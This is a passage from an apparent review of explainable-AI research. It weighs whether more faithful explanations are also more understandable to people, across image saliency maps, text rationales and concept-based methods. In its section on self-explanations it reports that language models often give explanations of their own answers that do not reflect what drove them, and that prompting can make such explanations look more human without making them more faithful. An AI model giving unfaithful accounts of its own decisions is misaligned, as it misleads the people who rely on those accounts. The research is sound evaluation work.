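Baer and colleagues changed only fidelity, whereas replacing one real method with another also changes the explanation's appearance and complexity. Their experiment is therefore better evidence of cause and effect, but comparisons of real methods are closer to the choice a developer faces. Fidelity may well help people, but they may still gain nothing when a developer picks the method with the highest deletion score.

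Researchers would have to run both designs on the same network to find out. They could train a network on data with a planted feature, then remove the feature to check that the network depends on it, because high accuracy alone doesn't guarantee this, as Baer and colleagues point out. They could then explain the network with several attribution methods and measure each method's overlap score, deletion score and forward-simulation result. In a second part, they would shift one method's maps in small steps, which changes how faithful the maps are but not how they look. They would also test a group without maps to see whether poor maps make people's predictions worse.

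If existing methods have less than 70% overlap, Baer and colleagues' results would lead us to expect no detectable relation between the methods' fidelity and people's predictions, and a sufficiently better method could still help a lot. If the methods have more than 85% overlap and people predict no better with the best than with the worst, something else must be limiting them, perhaps clutter or the maps' failure to show what the network is responding to. Shifting the maps would then test whether fidelity matters for a real network. If people predicted just as well when the maps pointed to the wrong place, they were not using the maps.

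## Does the answer change for text and language models?

In text, a segment is called a rationale and consists of the words that an explanation keeps. As in the Dresden experiments, researchers can show only the rationale to a model or a person and test whether either can still work out the label. Language models can also write explanations of their own answers, which makes a new test possible.

### Scoring the words that an explanation keeps

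*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brings together seven collections of texts in which people marked the evidence for the correct label. It scores a rationale with the same two drops that researchers use for images: the sufficiency drop, from keeping only the rationale, and the necessity drop (which it calls comprehensiveness), from removing it. A good rationale therefore has a low sufficiency score and a high comprehensiveness score.

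Take a one-sentence film review: "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." Suppose a classifier gives it a score of 0.98 for "negative". With invented scores for the altered versions, three possible rationales compare as follows:

| Rationale | Score for the rationale alone | Score for the other words | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
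| dull, predictable | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| dull, predictable, failed | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.58 |

"Dull" is nearly enough by itself to support the label "negative", but removing it changes almost nothing because the other words also support that label. People's rationales can leave out evidence in the same way, since someone who has to justify the label may stop after marking "dull". DeYoung and colleagues therefore had people mark all the evidence in some of the collections.

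They also tested three methods that give every word an importance score: the model's attention weights, gradients and LIME. For each method, they kept or removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the drops. These are the results for film reviews:

| Method | Agreement with people's rationales | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
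| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with people in five of the seven collections, but it never had the best score for either measure of fidelity. LIME had the best scores for both in six collections, and in two of those it also agreed best with people. LIME may have an advantage on the fidelity measures because it finds its weights by deleting words and recording the output, much as the measures do. Agreement with people's rationales measures plausibility, but it doesn't show whether anyone can use the explanation.

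### Guessing the verdict from a few words

Many methods search for the shortest sufficient rationale, on the assumption that short rationales are easiest for people to understand. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, using film reviews from the same benchmark. Their model, LimitedInk, has one part that selects a set share of the words and another that classifies the review from those words alone. DeYoung and colleagues regard rationales from such models as faithful by construction, because the classifying part receives nothing else. However, LimitedInk's two parts are trained together, so the selection could in principle encode the label, as it did with L2X.

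Shen and colleagues took 100 reviews that the model had classified correctly and made ten versions of each. Five showed words the model selected, at lengths from 10% to 50% of the review, and five showed random words grouped into similar runs. Each of the 110 online workers saw only one version of any review and guessed whether the whole review was positive or negative.

When rationales were 10% of a review's length, the model's words helped workers no more than random words did. Workers were right 61% of the time with the model's words and 63% with random words. Each figure comes from roughly 580 answers, so chance could easily produce a two-point gap. Shen and colleagues report a significant difference at this length, but it is in which labels people chose, not how often they were right. The reviews in this collection average 774 words and punctuation marks, so even the shortest rationales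 had around 77.

The model's words became more useful as the rationales got longer. The table gives F1 scores, which reflect both how often people were right when they chose a label and what share of the reviews with that label they found.

| Share of the review | Negative, model's words | Negative, random words | Positive, model's words | Positive, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
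| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

People's accuracy with the words the model selected levelled off at around 40% of the review, whereas most earlier work on these reviews had used rationales of 10% to 30%. As with the smallest sufficient sets of pixels, searching for the fewest words removes some that people would have used. Shen and colleagues describe a rationale that kept "life-affirming" but dropped the "not" before it. The label was correct, but the phrase now meant the opposite of what the reviewer had written.

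The experiment supports a weak form of the correspondence claim. Words that the model relied on helped people more than random words did, provided there were enough of them. Because random words are an extreme comparison, we can't tell whether a rationale that is only somewhat more faithful than another also helps people more.

### When a model explains its own answer

A chatbot can name the words that mattered to its answer, but nothing guarantees that it names the right ones. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, check such explanations in four steps:

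1. The model classifies a text, for example a film review. Madsen and colleagues keep only the texts it gets right.
2. They ask it to list the most important words, "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined". Alternatively, they ask it to black out those words itself, or to rewrite the text with as few edits as possible so that the sentiment becomes the opposite.
3. If the model gave a list, a program replaces the listed words with a marker that says they are redacted.
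4. A fresh session classifies the altered text. It may answer "unknown".

A list or a redaction passes if the fresh session can no longer classify the text, and a rewritten text passes if the label changes as requested. The session has to be fresh because a model that has just written a "positive" version may call it positive for that reason alone. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, confirm that keeping the earlier exchange in view greatly affects the answer. In one example, a model was asked to change a maths problem so that the answer became 25, but it answered 26 when it solved the new problem.

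Madsen and colleagues tested five models on four tasks and found that no kind of explanation was reliable throughout. For film reviews, Llama 2 was most faithful when it rewrote the text, Mistral when it listed words, and Falcon 40B when it blacked out words. The largest Llama 2 model's rewritten texts passed the faithfulness test only on film reviews, and its word lists passed only on two other tasks. Rewording the prompts made little difference to its results. Finding that a model explains one kind of answer well therefore gives little reason to trust its explanations of another.

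If a model claims that nobody could classify the text without certain words, and then classifies it without them, the claim is false. Passing this test is therefore necessary for an explanation of this kind to be faithful, but it isn't sufficient. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model could pass by blacking out the entire review, although they didn't see this happen. A fresh session might also answer "unknown" because the text has so many gaps, regardless of which words are missing. One could control for this by redacting the same number of other words.

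Rewritten texts have a similar weakness. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) includes example prompts in which the model turns a dull film into one that was "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". Almost any classifier would label the new text "positive", so the new label is little help in explaining why this one labelled the original "negative".

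In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) measured how far such edits overshoot. In one test, they gave seven language models a few facts about a house and asked whether it cost more than $1.5 million. There were only 1,600 possible houses, so they could run each model on all of them and find exactly where its answer changed. When they asked OpenAI's o3 to change the facts so that its answer would flip, it succeeded every time. But when the new house had to cost more than $1.5 million, 46% of its answers were the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet and four floors. Those changes were larger than needed, and a user could learn from them only that bigger houses cost more.

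Mayne and colleagues then asked for the smallest change that would flip the answer. In a similar task about people's incomes, the average pass rate fell from 97% to 36%, because the models now made changes that were too small. No model found the smallest sufficient change in more than 32% of cases on any task.

A poor result on a faithfulness test can also make explanations look less faithful than they are. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, asked a model with seven billion parameters for the single most important word in short messages. Hiding that word changed the model's answer in only 12% of cases. They then hid each word in turn to find the one with the most influence on the model's score. Even hiding that word changed the answer in only 34% of cases, presumably because other words carried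 the same sentiment. Since 34% was roughly the highest rate that one-word explanations could reach, the model achieved about a third of what was possible.

Doi and colleagues trained the model on the influential words they had found, and its pass rate on new messages rose to 30%. Training it on the correct labels instead left the rate at 13%. Training on one kind of explanation also tended to improve the other kinds, which suggests that the model had learned more than a format.

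### Explanations that look more human

Kalyvas and colleagues tested the same explanations for fidelity and for agreement with people. Ten models from two families rewrote film reviews and pairs of sentences to flip the labels the models themselves had given. The researchers recorded how often the label flipped and what share of the edits fell on words that people had marked as evidence.

Larger models did better on both fidelity and plausibility. For film reviews, the smallest Llama model's edits changed its own label 4% of the time and the largest model's did so 89% of the time, while the share of edits that fell on text people consider evidence rose from 33% to 50%. Across models, then, more faithful explanations were also more plausible, but model size may cause both. A larger model is generally better at following instructions and at recognising what people consider evidence, and either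 ability could improve the scores without any link between fidelity and plausibility.

Comparing prompts on the same model removes the influence of model size. One prompt told the models to name the words behind their label first and then change only those words. Compared with the plain prompt, it raised the share of edits on people's evidence in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, while the flip rate rose in 11 and fell in 9. In all six combinations with the three largest Qwen models, the edits agreed better with people but flipped the label less often. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that this prompt makes explanations look better without making them more faithful, and for these three models it made them somewhat less faithful.

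Neither measure shows whether people can use the explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that self-explanations helped people predict a model's answers to altered questions, despite doubts about their fidelity. Without an explanation, people tended to assume that the model would repeat its original answer. Explanations reduced this tendency, especially when the original answer was wrong. How much they helped depended on how the researchers had altered the questions. How convincing an explanation is may be a poor guide to how much it helps, since Madsen and colleagues cite earlier work that found no correlation between the two.

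### Reasoning that trains models and reasoning that people can follow

Many language models write pages of reasoning before they answer, and developers use this text to train smaller models. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked whether the reasoning that trains a model best is also the easiest for people to follow.

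They used questions about which events in a person's life happened at the same time, each with a short list of facts. Four small models learned from 3,798 questions with correct answers and one of four kinds of reasoning:

- the original reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model
- short summaries of that reasoning, written by GPT-4o-mini
- explanations of that reasoning, also written by GPT-4o-mini
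- correct reasoning that a program had assembled from the relevant facts

The program's reasoning came from the same group's *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), whose task lets researchers check the reasoning separately from the answer.

Three of the four models answered 950 new questions most accurately after learning from R1's original reasoning. The program's reasoning was among the least useful for training, but people found it easier to follow. For each kind of reasoning, 25 people read five examples and rated them from 1 to 5. R1's reasoning scored 3.46 for whether they could follow each step without confusion, and the program's scored 4.84. For mental demand, R1's reasoning scored 4.65 and the program's scored 2.31.

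Bhambri and colleagues measured how well one model's text taught other models, not fidelity, which is a relation between an explanation and the decision it explains. So their finding that what worked best for the models worked worst for people isn't evidence against the correspondence claim. R1's reasoning could be excellent teaching material even if it had no influence on R1's own answers. The program's reasoning didn't come from a model's decision, so there was nothing for it to be faithful to.

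Retraining tests for images, such as the one in the bird study, have the same limit. People's ratings of the reasoning are also closer to plausibility than to interpretability, because the raters didn't have to use the reasoning for anything. One question covered "faithfulness", but only in the sense of consistency with the listed facts. The finding that text useful to a model can be hard for people to follow is therefore an analogy for the correspondence claim.

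A direct test would have to establish whether R1's answers depended on its reasoning. Madsen and colleagues describe earlier work that tested this in other models by inserting an error, such as "2 + 3 = 6", into the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changed to match the error. The answer changed more often for some models and tasks than for others. After checking R1 this way, researchers could ask people to use the same pieces of reasoning to predict its answers to new questions, and see whether the more faithful pieces helped them more.

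### What carries over from images

Words keep more of their meaning in isolation than pixels do. "Dull" is a criticism in most sentences, whereas a white patch could be part of a lighthouse, a cloud or a wall. Researchers can also tell a language model that some words are missing and let it answer "unknown", but they can't tell a ResNet what the black area in a picture means. A heavily redacted text may still be an unusual input, though probably less of a problem than a photograph that is 95% black. Low scores on text are therefore somewhat easier to interpret, although removing a "not" can still reverse the meaning of what remains.

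Models that take pictures and answer in words can be tested on images without black areas or gaps. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used an image editor to remove one object, such as a backpack, from a picture and fill in the background, producing about 5,300 test cases from roughly 3,400 pictures. Eight models answered a question about both versions and explained their answers. Explanations sometimes left out the object when removing it had changed the model's scores a great deal, and mentioned it when removing it had changed them little. Explanations written after the answer tracked these changes better than reasoning written before it. As a control, the same editor redrew pictures without removing anything, and the scores changed less. This is a rough measure of fidelity, because an explanation can mention a backpack without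 claiming that it mattered.

Language models produce explanations differently from Grad-CAM, which computes its map with a fixed formula that doesn't depend on what people like to see. A language model writes its explanation, and developers commonly train these models on which answers people prefer. This training can make explanations more convincing without making them more faithful. In an experiment by Kalyvas and colleagues, changing the prompt was enough to have this effect. A sensible-looking explanation is therefore weaker evidence of faithfulness when a language model wrote it than when it is a heat map, unless someone has tuned the heat map to look human, as Liu and colleagues did.

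## How should explanation methods be evaluated?

If more faithful explanations were also more interpretable, a developer could rank explanation methods by a computed score and skip the user study. A score can take half a minute per method, while a study may need hundreds of participants. If they are not, a method can do well on one kind of measure and badly on the other. Maps like BagNet's, which contained the whole answer but were hard for people to read, can get high fidelity scores. Explanations can also do well in a study with people while having little to do with the model. Naveed and colleagues, for example, had people judge six qualities, ranging from trust to mental effort, but fidelity was not among them.

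### What the two sides object to

Jacovi and Goldberg want fidelity to be measured without involving people. This rules out asking people whether an explanation is good. It also rules out comparing the explanation with evidence that people marked, since they mark what the model should have used, and measuring how well people do a task with the explanation, since an explainer like the one with the punctuation marks would pass that test.

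*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) adds that the evidence people mark doesn't depend on the model, so a map gets the same score whichever network it explains. This flaw is easy to miss because the score is right whenever a network happens to use the evidence people expect.

Others count plausibility as a merit. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a framework for evaluating explanations, lists agreement with human expectations as one property of a good explanation, because this agreement helps people accept and interpret it. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) calls usefulness to the user the ultimate goal and treats plausibility as a precondition for understanding. The wolf classifier is a counterexample, at least if plausibility means agreement with expectations. Most students understood the highlighted snow, but a score that rewarded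 plausibility would have penalised that explanation even though it exposed the classifier's fault.

Müller and colleagues object instead that most evaluations measure only fidelity. They want interpretability measured as well, and cite a 2023 survey of user studies by Rong and others in support. They don't want methods that make sense to people but misrepresent the network. But a developer can't learn from a fidelity score whether people can make sense of a map, and a map that makes no sense to them can lead them to distrust a network that works well.

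This is compatible with the position of Jacovi and Goldberg, who restrict how researchers may measure fidelity but agree that usefulness is worth measuring separately. The conflict is with anyone who rewards plausibility for its own sake or treats it as evidence of fidelity, a confusion that several papers reviewed in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) warn against.

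Jacovi and Goldberg list forward simulation, in which people use an explanation to predict a model's output, among the existing ways to check fidelity, although it also depends on people's abilities. Success shows that the explanation contains information about the output, but failure may only mean that people couldn't understand the explanation.

### Which measure matters depends on the purpose

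A developer looking for a model's faults needs a faithful explanation above all, since an explanation that looks odd may be a sign of a fault. The explanation also has to be readable enough for the developer to notice the fault.

When people use a model to help them make decisions, explanations should be evaluated by the quality of those decisions. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* describes a disagreement about whether explanations must also be faithful. Some researchers regard unfaithful explanations as misleading, while others think an approximate explanation can be enough for a particular user and task. Both can be right. A short explanation that leaves out minor factors may be good enough, but one that helps only because it looks better when the model is right will stop helping if that correlation disappears. Measuring the quality of decisions before then wouldn't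 reveal this risk.

Some uses require explanations to be both faithful and understandable. Lenders in the United States must tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the decision. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that the regulations and the purpose of the law both require these reasons to reflect what the model used. Applicants gain little from a notice they can't understand, and an inaccurate notice, however clear, could lead them to pay off a debt that played no part in the decision.

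People may also want to learn about the subject itself, and fidelity to the network doesn't guarantee that. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model to imitate the network. The imitation had an $R^2$ (where 1 is a perfect match) of 0.92 against the network's outputs, but only 0.67 against the actual costs. The network scored 0.87 against the actual costs, and a linear model fitted directly to them scored 0.78. The imitation reproduced most of what the network did but missed what made the network more accurate than a simple model.

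### Fidelity is several measures

Two of the most common fidelity scores come from deletion and insertion curves. Deletion starts with the full photograph, removes its parts from the most to the least important, and records the network's score for its original label after each step. Insertion starts with an empty or blurred picture and adds the parts in the same order. If $S_q$ is the most important share $q$ of the picture, the two results are the areas under the curves:

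$$\text{deletion} = \int_0^1 p_{\hat c}(x_{\setminus S_q})\,dq \qquad\qquad \text{insertion} = \int_0^1 p_{\hat c}(x_{S_q})\,dq$$

A faithful map should have a low deletion score, because the network's score falls sharply early in deletion, and a high insertion score, because the network's score recovers early in insertion. Deletion tests necessity and insertion tests sufficiency, and both tests cover all segment sizes instead of one.

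The lighthouse with three regions shows that the two can disagree. A and B are the halves of the tower and C is the lantern room. If one deletes them in the order A, C, B, the network's score goes from 0.9 to 0.6, 0.1 and 0. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of (0.75 + 0.35 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.383. Since A and B are interchangeable, there are only three different orders:

| Order of importance | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
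|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 0.383 | 0.383 |
| C, A, B | 0.483 | 0.550 |
| A, B, C | 0.550 | 0.483 |

The order A, C, B is the best by deletion and the worst by insertion. All the numbers come from the same eight scores, so the mask doesn't cause the disagreement. Removing half the tower and then the lantern room destroys the evidence fastest, but half the tower is a poor first part to add when building the evidence back up.

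The same happens with real methods. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) tested Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, the method behind XRAI, on three networks and two collections of photographs. For a ResNet50 on ImageNet, Grad-CAM had the better insertion score (54.8 against 49.1), but Integrated Gradients had the better deletion score (11.5 against 12.7). The same reversal occurred in all six combinations of network and collection. A developer's choice between the methods would therefore depend on which of these two standard measures of fidelity they used. The reversal probably arises partly because Integrated Gradients maps highlight scattered pixels.

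Other measures check the values on the map as well as their order. Infidelity treats the map as a prediction of how much the network's score will fall when the input changes:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^{\top} I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of importance values, $I$ is a random change to the input and $s$ is the network's score. For the lighthouse, let $I$ be 1 for each removed region and 0 for the others. The product $\phi^{\top} I$ is then the sum of the removed regions' values, and infidelity is the average squared difference between this sum and the actual fall in the score. Lower infidelity is better. Removing regions one at a time gave importance values of 0.3, 0.3 and 0 for A, B and C, while the Shapley values were 0.267, 0.267 and 0.367.

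| Changes tested | Infidelity of the removal values | Infidelity of the Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| One region removed at a time | 0 | 0.046 |
| Every combination of regions removed | 0.097 | 0.035 |

The ranking of explanations can reverse under the same formula, depending on which changes the researcher tests. The removal values exactly predict the effect of removing any single region, but they predict a fall of only 0.3 when A and C are both removed, and the actual fall is 0.8.

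Shanklin and colleagues prove that any one of three measures of faithfulness (infidelity, sufficiency and necessity) can rank two explanations in the opposite order from the other two measures. They trace such disagreements to three choices: what the explanation claims about the model, which altered inputs to compare with the original, and how to combine the results. Calling an explanation "faithful" doesn't specify these choices, so a researcher has to justify them by how the explanation will be used. Guo and colleagues respond to the same disagreement by training a network to produce explanation maps that score well on their ten measures, but this can help only where the measures don't conflict.

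What replaces the removed parts of an image can also matter. In the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, replacing them with black hid the differences between methods. But *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) found consistent trends on ordinary photographs with black, blur or noise. The two results may be compatible, because the black used in the MRI study was extreme.

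*Rethinking Saliency Maps* also argues that most fidelity scores cover only the question "Why husky?", although users often want to know "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". People in the second Dresden experiment had to make this kind of comparison, telling deserts from wheat fields. But a Grad-CAM map for "desert" shows whatever counts towards that class, which may include features the two landscapes share. The map can therefore be faithful and still not help people much in telling them apart.

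### Two methods that claim both qualities

HU-MCD and ConEx are designed to be both faithful and easy to understand. They explain a label through concepts, such as an animal's beak or fur, instead of a heat map alone.

Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, describe how HU-MCD works:

1. The Segment Anything Model, a program trained on outlines that people had annotated, cuts 400 photographs of a class into regions.
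2. The network processes each region separately. Instead of only painting the rest in one colour, the method carries the mask through the network's layers and discards activity that comes only from hidden areas.
3. The method groups regions with similar internal representations. Each group is a concept.
4. It splits the network's last internal representation into a part for each concept and a remainder. Only a linear step follows, so the contributions of all the parts add up to the class score.

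The remainder makes the sum in the last step match the score however poor the concepts are, so the match doesn't guarantee fidelity. An evaluation should measure how much of the score the concepts explain without the remainder.

To test understanding, Grobrügge and colleagues showed 41 people a photograph with one highlighted region and asked which of five concepts from the same class the region belonged to. Each concept was represented by example regions. People were right 70% of the time with HU-MCD, 43% with an older method called ACE and 31% with MCD, which HU-MCD extends. Guessing would give 20%, and the researchers excluded participants who scored below that. To test fidelity, they deleted and inserted whole concepts in 500 photographs. HU-MCD did better than ACE, and about as well as MCD or better.

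ConEx starts from words. GPT-4o proposes visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and a segmentation program looks for them in the photographs. ConEx keeps attributes that occur often enough and that cover enough of the object. It then finds a direction in the network's internal representation for each concept $k$ by subtracting the average for 100 regions without the concept, $\mu_k^-$, from the average for 100 regions with it, $\mu_k^+$:

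$$v_k = \mu_k^+ - \mu_k^-$$

This direction shows where the concept appears in a new photograph. ConEx multiplies the result by a map from layer-wise relevance propagation, so that only areas with both the concept and relevance to the class stand out. It weights each concept by the relative fall in the class score when the concept's area is blank,

$$w_k = \frac{p_c(x) - p_c(x\setminus k)}{p_c(x)}$$

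and adds up the weighted maps. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

In the same matching task with 58 people, ConEx scored 72%, ACE 58% and MCD 34%. On ImageNet with a ResNet50, ConEx had an insertion score of 59.1 and a deletion score of 8.5, better than eight established attribution methods. Building Grad-CAM into ConEx improved Grad-CAM's insertion score from 54.9 to 58.7 and its deletion score from 12.7 to 8.9.

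By these measures, the explanations became more readable without becoming less faithful. But ConEx sets its weights using a deletion test, so its good deletion score comes partly from its design. Both methods also work with connected regions, which may do better in removal tests for reasons unrelated to the network. A test that relies less on masks supports ConEx. It uses FunnyBirds, a collection in which researchers can remove individual parts of a bird. ConEx scored 0.64 for highlighting only important parts, compared with 0.61 for the next best method.

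The studies show that people can tell the concepts apart, but not that the concepts are "interpretable" in the sense of helping people understand the network better. Participants matched regions to groups of similar regions, a task that could also be easy if a program had grouped the regions by appearance, without using a network. They didn't predict the network's output or see the heat maps that ConEx beat on fidelity.

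The results for the two older methods, ACE and MCD, support the correspondence claim less well. People did better with ACE than with MCD in both studies, but MCD was more faithful in the ConEx comparison. It scored 48.2 against ACE's 44.9 for inserting concepts, where higher is better, and 9.6 against 10.8 for deleting them, where lower is better. A developer choosing between the two would again pick ACE based on the human studies and MCD based on faithfulness to the network.

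The choice of concepts can also hide a network's faults. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues hope that concepts familiar to people will reduce the influence of accidental backgrounds on explanations. But if the network relies on the background, a faithful explanation has to show it. ConEx's filter could remove snow even if GPT-4o proposed it, because snow covers little of a wolf. HU-MCD divides up the whole photograph, and its concepts for a species of frog included human hands. Running both methods on the wolf classifier would be a good test of whether they reveal a fault that their users don't expect.

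### Diagnosing a single segment

*Towards Transparent AI* (2025) notes that a segment that looks unreasonable may indicate a fault in the network or in the explanation method. Nobody can tell which by looking at the segment, but testing it on both people and the network narrows down the possibilities. In the table, the network succeeds if it gives the segment the label it gave the full photograph, and people succeed if most of them recognise what the photograph showed.

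| Who succeeds | Network | Explanation method | Mask | Participants | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | May use the same evidence as people | May have found only part of the evidence | Outline may reveal the class | May have guessed from the options | Put the mask on another class; test the rest of the photograph |
| Only the network | May use cues that people can't | May have chosen an unreadable segment unnecessarily | Outline may trigger the label | May lack expertise | Look for readable segments with the same score |
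| Only people | May rely on something else | May have missed what drove the decision | May disturb the network | May fill in missing parts from memory | Change the fill; remove the segment from the full photograph |
| Neither | May need evidence from all over the picture | May have chosen an irrelevant area | May hide too much | May find the task too hard | Enlarge the segment; compare it with other segments of the same size |

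The best outcome is that both succeed, but the explanation may still leave out a second reason, such as the panda's bamboo, so one should also test the rest of the photograph. Laying the mask over a photograph of another class shows whether part of the success comes from the mask's outline.

When the network can classify a segment but people can't, researchers can search for larger, more connected segments that receive the same score. If people recognise one of these, the method chose poorly among several sufficient segments, although researchers still have to check that the network used the recognisable one in the full photograph. If the search finds no segment that people recognise, the network probably relies on cues that laypeople can't use. Researchers can then show the original segment to experts to test whether laypeople lack the knowledge to recognise it. For example, an ornithologist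 may recognise a wing feather that a layperson can't.

The gaze segments of objects in Dresden are an example of the third outcome, although they came from people rather than an explanation method. Here one should first change the mask's fill and soften its edges. If the network's score recovers, the mask was probably the problem. If it doesn't, one can remove the segment from the full photograph. A large fall in the score means the segment mattered but wasn't enough alone. A small fall means either that the segment was irrelevant or that something else in the picture could replace it, as when there are two lighthouses. Removing several parts together can distinguish these cases.

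If both the network and people fail with the segment an explanation method chose, the segment may be too small. Researchers can enlarge it to find the size at which each begins to succeed. If random segments of the same size work as well as the one the method chose, the method has found nothing useful. If segments of that size drawn by people work for the network, better evidence was available and the method may have missed it. The method could still be right, though, if the network relied on weaker evidence in the full photograph. To find out, researchers need a network with a planted cue, so that they know the correct explanation in advance.

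### A study that could decide more

The Dresden experiment was close to a direct comparison, but its tasks, resolution and mask shapes favoured different sides. A larger version could remove most of these differences.

The study could use objects, indoor scenes and landscapes, with six similar classes of each type and 200 photographs per type. After seeing a segment, people choose among the six labels. The network's output should be restricted to the same labels, which only requires computing the softmax over those six classes. Random guessing would then be right one time in six for both people and the network. The main part of the study should include only photographs that the explained network classifies correctly, so that the true label and the network's original decision are the same.

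**Segments.** Cutting each photograph into 100 pieces of equal area can give all segments similar outlines. An attribution method's score for a piece is the sum of its pixels' scores. People click on pieces from most to least important until they have chosen 30. The top 5, 15 and 30 pieces form segments of three sizes, so human segments can grow, which they couldn't in the Dresden study. This procedure tests where the methods place importance, but it removes XRAI's own regions and Grad-CAM's smooth shapes. A smaller test with the original outlines would show how much those regions and shapes contribute.

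People and networks should receive the same masked image files, at the network's resolution. Repeating part of the study with the masked areas filled in grey instead of black would test whether the fill colour affects the results. Blurring the masked areas would be a poor choice, because people could recognise the type of scene, and perhaps the class, from the remaining colours.

**A second network.** Two networks with different designs learn from the same photographs, and Grad-CAM and XRAI explain both. Each network then classifies the explanations of both. With invented numbers, the result might be:

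| | Segments explaining network 1 | Segments explaining network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 classifies correctly | 70% | 60% |
| Network 2 classifies correctly | 62% | 69% |

Network 1 does 10 points better with its own explanations than with network 2's, and network 2 does 7 points better with its own than with network 1's. This pattern could not arise just because one network or one set of segments was better overall. It would therefore support the self-classification hypothesis much more directly than a comparison with human segments, which may just contain better evidence. Comparing the networks this way requires both to have classified the full photographs correctly.

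**Participants.** Each photograph has six kinds of segment: one from people, one from each of the two methods applied to each of the two networks, and one random. With three sizes of each kind, 600 photographs yield 10,800 segments. Collecting twenty answers per segment requires 216,000 answers, or 300 from each of 720 people. That is a large study, though Colin and colleagues recruited more people. Nobody should see more than one segment of the same photograph, because seeing one could help them identify the others.

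For each segment, researchers would compare the share of people who recognise it with the network's sufficiency and necessity scores, keeping the two scores separate. They should make these comparisons within each image type and segment size. With 200 photographs, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. Comparing Grad-CAM's segment with XRAI's in the same photograph would be better still, because differences in difficulty between photographs could produce a correlation even within one image type. Researchers would check whether more people recognise the more faithful of the two segments. If faithfulness and recognition are unrelated, this should happen in about half the photographs.

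Recognition is a limited test of usefulness. As Müller and colleagues acknowledge, a photograph is harder to classify when 95% of it is hidden, so their experiment couldn't measure any benefit of having an explanation. Another group of participants should therefore see the full photographs, with or without the maps, and then predict how the network will label new ones, including some it gets wrong.
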